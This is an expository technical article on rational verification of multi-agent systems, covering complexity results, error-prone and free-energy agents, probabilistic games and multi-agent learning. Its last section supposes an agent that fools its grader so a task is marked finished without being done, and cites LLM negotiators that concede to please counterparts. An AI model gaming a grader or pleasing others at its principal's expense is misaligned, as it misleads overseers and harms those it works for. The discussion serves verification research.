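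Whether a run satisfies a GR(1) goal does not depend on any finite beginning of the run, so these goals cannot directly require one meeting or forbid one crash. An analyst can often get around this by adding a variable to the model that records whether the event has happened. If the variable becomes true at the first crash and then stays true, "never crash" is equivalent to "this variable is false infinitely often". But each such variable can double the number of states, so some of the computational difficulty moves from the goals to the model.

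Mean-payoff goals judge each agent by its long-run average payoff instead of by whether a formula is satisfied. The algorithm uses the punishment test from the previous section to look for a run that satisfies φ and gives each agent at least the payoff it could secure by deviating. These goals can express how well an agent does but not the order of events, and a single collision between the grid robots would not change their long-run averages.

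Gutierrez and colleagues obtain the following results for E-Nash when the model lists every state explicitly.

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |
| Mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

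NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The improvement over 2EXPTIME is large, but it does not remove the growth in the gossip experiment. The servers' goals in that experiment were already in GR(1), and the GR(1) algorithm takes time exponential in the number of agents. The number of states also doubles with each added server. These results help most when a system has a few agents with complicated recurring goals, and least when it has many simple agents.

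Many real goals combine a task with a level of performance. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) describes two warehouse robots that must keep serving two loading bays. Each delivery adds 4 to one bay's score, and other traffic can cause delays that subtract 1 from both scores. By alternating between the bays, the robots can guarantee each an average of ⅓ per step. Always serving the same bay would raise its average but neglect the other, so the task and the payoff must be checked together. Deciding whether a group can guarantee both a temporal requirement and an average payoff is 2EXPTIME-complete in general, even with a single payoff. The problem is easier if the temporal requirement is in GR(1).

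Other numerical goals can make the problem harder. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25), Brice studies whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a chosen range. For subgame-perfect equilibria, this problem is NP-complete in both parity games and mean-payoff games. The parity result does not contradict the 2EXPTIME bound, because goals in parity games are already given as priorities and need no translation from LTL.

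In energy games, where a player must keep a running balance from falling below zero, the same question is undecidable for Nash equilibria, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. With discounted payoffs, where later rewards count for less, the question is at least as hard as a problem not known to be decidable. The 2021 survey calls for richer preferences, but for some natural ways of describing what agents want, there may be no algorithm that answers the question.

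### Shortcuts that fail or fall short

Model checkers often merge states that behave alike to get a smaller, bisimilar model. If strategies depend only on past states, this merging can create or destroy Nash equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues tested two bisimilar games with three players. PRALINE and MCMAS, whose strategies do not take past actions into account, found an equilibrium in the six-state game but none in the five-state one. EVE found an equilibrium in both games.

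EVE avoids the problem by letting strategies depend on everyone's past actions as well as past states. Merging is then safe if each joint action leads to matching states in both models. But this assumes that every agent can see what every other agent does.

Looking for approximate equilibria doesn't make the problem easier when goals are all-or-nothing. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a player who gains by changing strategy gains 1, so for any tolerance ε below 1 the approximate equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

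An analyst who already knows the agents' strategies could skip the search and only check that they form an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies this task in games that involve chance and last a fixed number of rounds. Each agent's goal is to reach one of its target states. Even with these simple goals, checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium needs only polynomial memory, although it is the stricter concept, because the check splits into parts that can run in parallel, while the Nash check has steps that must run in sequence. Some of the difficulty may come from the compact input, since the number of rounds is written in binary and 20 digits can stand for about a million rounds.

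The most serious obstacle is imperfect information. EVE assumes that agents see the whole state of the system and all past actions, which is unlikely when they belong to competing owners. If agents see only part of what happens, Non-Emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are all undecidable for three or more agents. Two agents may have to cooperate against a third while seeing different things, and there is no general limit on how much reasoning about each other's observations this can require. The 2020 paper proposes extending EVE's algorithm to restricted kinds of imperfect information for which the questions are still decidable.

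## Does it apply to agents that err or that were trained?

Gutierrez and his co-authors argue in their 2021 survey that people are not perfectly rational, so verifying systems that include people will require models of human choice from behavioural economics. At the time, they knew of no work that attempted this. But software makes mistakes too. A robot can misread a distance, and a language model that samples its words at random will sometimes pick a bad one.

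### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot drives along an endless ledge. In each round it can steer straight or towards the edge, and its goal is never to fall. It can guarantee this by always steering straight, so it never falls in any equilibrium, and "the robot never falls" passes A-Nash.

Suppose the robot picks the better action with probability 0.88 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Its chance of making no mistakes is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, over ten rounds, and zero over infinitely many. The property therefore fails in practice even though it holds in every equilibrium. A lower constant error rate only delays the failure. At 0.999 per round, the robot has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, but still no chance of lasting forever. It could have such a chance only if its error rate kept shrinking. If the rate started at 0.12 and halved every round, the robot would have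 at least a 76% chance of never making a mistake.

"Eventually" properties tolerate errors better. If both handover robots try to be at the point in every round, and each succeeds with probability 0.88, they meet within three rounds about 99% of the time. Errors even remove the bad equilibrium, in which both robots mean to stay away. If each turns up by mistake in 12% of rounds, they meet after 69 rounds on average. So F(p ∧ q) fails A-Nash but holds with probability one for robots that make these errors. This relies on mistakes being harmless. If a robot first had to carry the part along the ledge for ten rounds without a mistake, the chance of a handover would be at most 0.28.

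The figure of 0.88 comes from a widely used model of imperfect choice, the Gibbs or softmax rule. An agent picks action a with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(β U(a))

Here π₀ is the agent's default behaviour, U(a) is the value of the action and β measures how strongly value influences the agent's choice. If two actions are equally likely by default and have values 1 and 0, an agent with β = 2 picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) derives the rule from an agent that balances expected value against a penalty for departing from its default. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) describes β as a degree of rationality. When β is near zero, the agent stays close to its default, and as β grows without limit, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1.

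Under this rule, serious mistakes are rare. If the two actions differ in value by 10 instead of 1, the chance of a slip drops from 12% to about two in a billion. Real mistakes need not work this way, since a faulty sensor does not become more reliable when more is at stake. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) raise another problem, for actions that have a natural order, in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*. The usual measures of decision effort ignore how close two actions are, so a driver who means to steer by 2 degrees is as likely to steer by 30 as by 3 if the two are equally valuable and equally common by default. An analyst who adds errors to a model therefore needs evidence about what kind of errors the agents make.

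### Free-Energy Equilibria

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Gutierrez, Wooldridge and Jan Kulveit, builds imperfect choice into the definition of equilibrium. Each agent has beliefs about how the future will unfold, and its preferences are represented by a second, "biased" probability model in which the futures it likes are more probable. The agent minimises its free energy, which captures the divergence between its beliefs and the biased model. In a free-energy equilibrium, as *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) defines it, every agent does this simultaneously.

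A simplified version, common in the wider literature, shows the mechanics. Agent i chooses its policy to minimise

Fᵢ = D(Qᵢ ‖ Pᵢ) − β E[Uᵢ]

Qᵢ is the probability distribution over futures that the agent expects under its policy, given what the others do. Pᵢ is the distribution under its default behaviour, D measures how far Qᵢ departs from Pᵢ, and E[Uᵢ] is the agent's expected utility under Qᵢ. For a single choice, the softmax rule gives the minimum.

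The parameter β sets the degree of rationality. As β grows, the penalty for departing from the default stops mattering and each agent maximises its expected utility. If the agents' beliefs are also correct, the condition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. Each agent computes Qᵢ from its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. A robot with a wrong map can be in equilibrium and still do badly, because no other policy looks better on its map.

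In a single round of the handover game, each robot gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise, and is equally likely by default to go or stay. With β = 2, the only equilibrium in this simplified sense has each robot going with probability 0.84. Both staying away is no longer an equilibrium, because a robot that expects the other to stay away is indifferent and goes half the time. But if going lowers a robot's payoff by 0.3 and β is 20, there is again an equilibrium in which both robots almost never go, as well as one in which they almost always do. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* likewise warns that agents may settle into an equilibrium in which a few control the others to their detriment.

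Hyland and colleagues present their concept as a way to model interactions and study cooperation, not as a verification method. In *Path Divergence Objective*, Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues develop a related model of individual decisions that aims to reproduce features such as curiosity and the gap between intention and behaviour. If an analyst already knew every agent's policy, an ordinary probabilistic model checker could compute how likely a property is to hold. Solving an equivalent of A-Nash would also require finding every free-energy equilibrium, and therefore knowing each agent's β, default behaviour and beliefs.

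### Chance with known odds

Training raises further problems. A learned agent can differ from the agent in the model in three ways:

- It may have learned a different goal from the one its designers assigned.
- It may act in an environment whose workings nobody has written down.
- Its strategy may keep changing as training continues.

*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) extends rational verification to systems that involve chance, which helps with some of this. It lets agents randomise and lets each joint action lead to several possible next states with known probabilities. An agent succeeds if it achieves its LTL goal with probability one. E-Nash and A-Nash remain 2EXPTIME-complete. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) proves that rational verification is PSPACE-complete if the objectives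 only concern reaching certain states or staying within them.

In one of the 2021 paper's examples, a sender and a receiver must transmit n blocks without a gap over a network that loses each block with probability p. After a loss they start again. If both have some chance of communicating at every stage, the data arrives eventually with probability one, so any such pair of strategies is an equilibrium. (Both staying idle forever is another, as in the handover game.)

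That guarantee puts no limit on the delay. With ten blocks and p = 0.12, two parties who always communicate need about 22 rounds on average. If each is idle half the time, and an idle round also breaks the transmission, they need nearly five million rounds. Both cases count as complete success, so neither party has a reason to become more reliable.

Requiring probability one also works badly for agents that err. If the analyst writes the ledge robot's mistakes into the model, so that a command to go straight turns it towards the edge 12% of the time, no strategy keeps it safe with probability one. Every strategy, including steering straight off the ledge, is then an equilibrium, because no change of strategy could achieve the goal.

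In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) instead let each agent maximise the probability of achieving its goal. The robot then has a reason to steer straight on a ledge ten rounds long. On an endless ledge, every strategy has probability zero of success, so the robot again has no reason to steer straight.

This more realistic goal makes E-Nash undecidable with three agents, even if they move one at a time and don't randomise. The proof builds a game in which one player simulates a simple computer program with two counters. The other two can quit during the game and continue only if certain probabilities are exactly right, which forces the simulation to be accurate. A suitable equilibrium exists exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

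Limiting the agents' memory makes the problem decidable again. In the table, s is the number of states in the system.

| Strategies allowed | E-Nash | Do given strategies form an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Any (finite memory if given) | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Can react to past states but not to others' actions | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| At most sᵏ memory states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
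| No memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Hyland and colleagues suggest reading the limit of sᵏ memory states as a "bounded rationality" assumption. The limit restricts how much an agent can remember, but the agent still finds the best strategy within that limit and carries it out without error. The assumption therefore does not describe the robot that errs 12% of the time.

The last column matters most for trained agents, because an engineer can inspect their strategies after training. But once the strategies are fixed and known, the engineer can compute the probability of a property without assuming an equilibrium. The equilibrium check instead determines whether any owner would gain by replacing its agent.

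Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford, which develops PRISM-games, has added neural networks to the model. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), Yan, Santos, Kwiatkowska and colleagues study agents that observe a continuous environment through a trained network, which sorts observations into finitely many categories. Their algorithms approximate equilibria over a limited number of steps, with automated parking and aircraft collision avoidance as test cases. An equilibrium can therefore account for the network's misclassifications. The analyst must know the network and the environment, and the algorithm computes the strategies instead of agents learning them through training. The method covers learned perception, but not learned goals or strategies that are still changing.

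### Learning in an unknown environment

Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, drop the requirement that anyone knows the environment's probabilities. Gutierrez and Wooldridge are the other two authors. Their algorithm, Almanac, trains a team of agents by trial and error to maximise a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying several LTL formulas:

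Σⱼ wⱼ · Pr(φⱼ)

Almanac translates each formula into an automaton that accepts a run if the run visits certain states infinitely often. The agents receive a reward of 1 for each visit. The discount γ applies only when a reward arrives, so each later reward counts for less, but a slow route to the goal does not reduce the total. With γ = 0.9, a run with endless visits earns a total of 10, and a run with only three visits earns 2.71. Hammond and colleagues prove that some value of γ makes the best policy for these rewards also the best for the formulas. How close to 1 γ must be depends on the game, which the agents do not know in advance.

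Their main theorem guarantees that the policies come within a certain error of an optimum if training continues indefinitely. The error vanishes if the policies are flexible enough, as with a sufficiently large neural network. The optimum is global if the agents share one set of parameters for the whole team's behaviour, but if each has its own, it is only local, meaning that no agent can improve the result alone. Two handover robots that both stay away forever meet that definition, though training is unlikely to lead there because it starts from random play.

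The theorem has eight conditions, including finitely many states and actions, smooth policies and uniformly random play at the start. Another condition is that the system can get from every state to every other under any policy. Taken literally, this rules out irreversible crashes. Almanac's random restarts make the condition easier to meet during training, but a robot in use has no such restarts.

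Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on small random games with one to five agents, training for 5,000 episodes and comparing the results with the true optimum from the model checker PRISM. The average shortfall in the weighted probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 and was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, which is large for a safety requirement. They also explain that they could not simply count successes, because a property of the form Gψ can look true in every observed state and still be false with probability one. For example, a robot that slips once in a million rounds will usually complete a 10,000-round test without a fault.

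Newer work can have a similar gap between what a theorem guarantees and what trained agents do. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) combines multi-agent learning with a planner. Its soundness theorem guarantees that every sequence of subtasks the planner returns satisfies the overall specification, but trained agents can still fail at a subtask.

Almanac handles an unknown environment, and its guarantee covers strategies that change during training. The guarantee requires all the agents to run the algorithm and share one objective, so it does not cover agents with conflicting goals. Hammond and colleagues note that single-agent learning methods can perform poorly and fail to converge when applied to several agents.

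In principle, an analyst could treat a learning algorithm as a single strategy, since it is a rule that turns past experience into actions. But the strategy would need a separate memory state for every possible setting of the network's weights. Even a network with only 1,000 32-bit weights has 2^32,000 possible settings, far too many for any of the methods above.

### Goals that differ from the assigned ones

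None of these methods tests whether an agent has the goal that the analyst wrote down. Suppose a designer wants an agent to finish a task but trains it on whether a grader marks the task as finished. If the analyst gives the agent the goal F finished, and the agent is able to finish, then "the task gets finished" passes A-Nash. But if the agent has learned F marked and can fool the grader, it never finishes the task in some equilibria. Almanac narrows this gap by computing rewards from the formula itself, but the formula can still leave out something the designer cares about.

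An experiment with language models suggests that a stated goal can be a poor guide to behaviour. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two models bid in sealed auctions where bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do. This is an easy test of rationality because a bidder needs no beliefs about its rivals. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of them, although its bids were close and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The property "the bidder who values the item most wins" therefore held despite the second model's errors, but "every bid is truthful" did not. Even the first model's perfect record is limited evidence for an "always" property, because 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

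Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a program that checks messages against the rules of the negotiation before passing them on. This filter made outcomes less variable for both models. For requirements that such a filter can enforce, safety no longer depends on the agents being rational.

Training may lead a negotiating agent to depart from its assigned goal. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which can make them agreeable, and Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that an agreeable agent has an incentive to concede too early. An agent told to get the best price may then behave as if it also wanted to please the other side. An analyst who specified only the price goal would be checking the wrong game, even if the agent pursued its learned goals perfectly.
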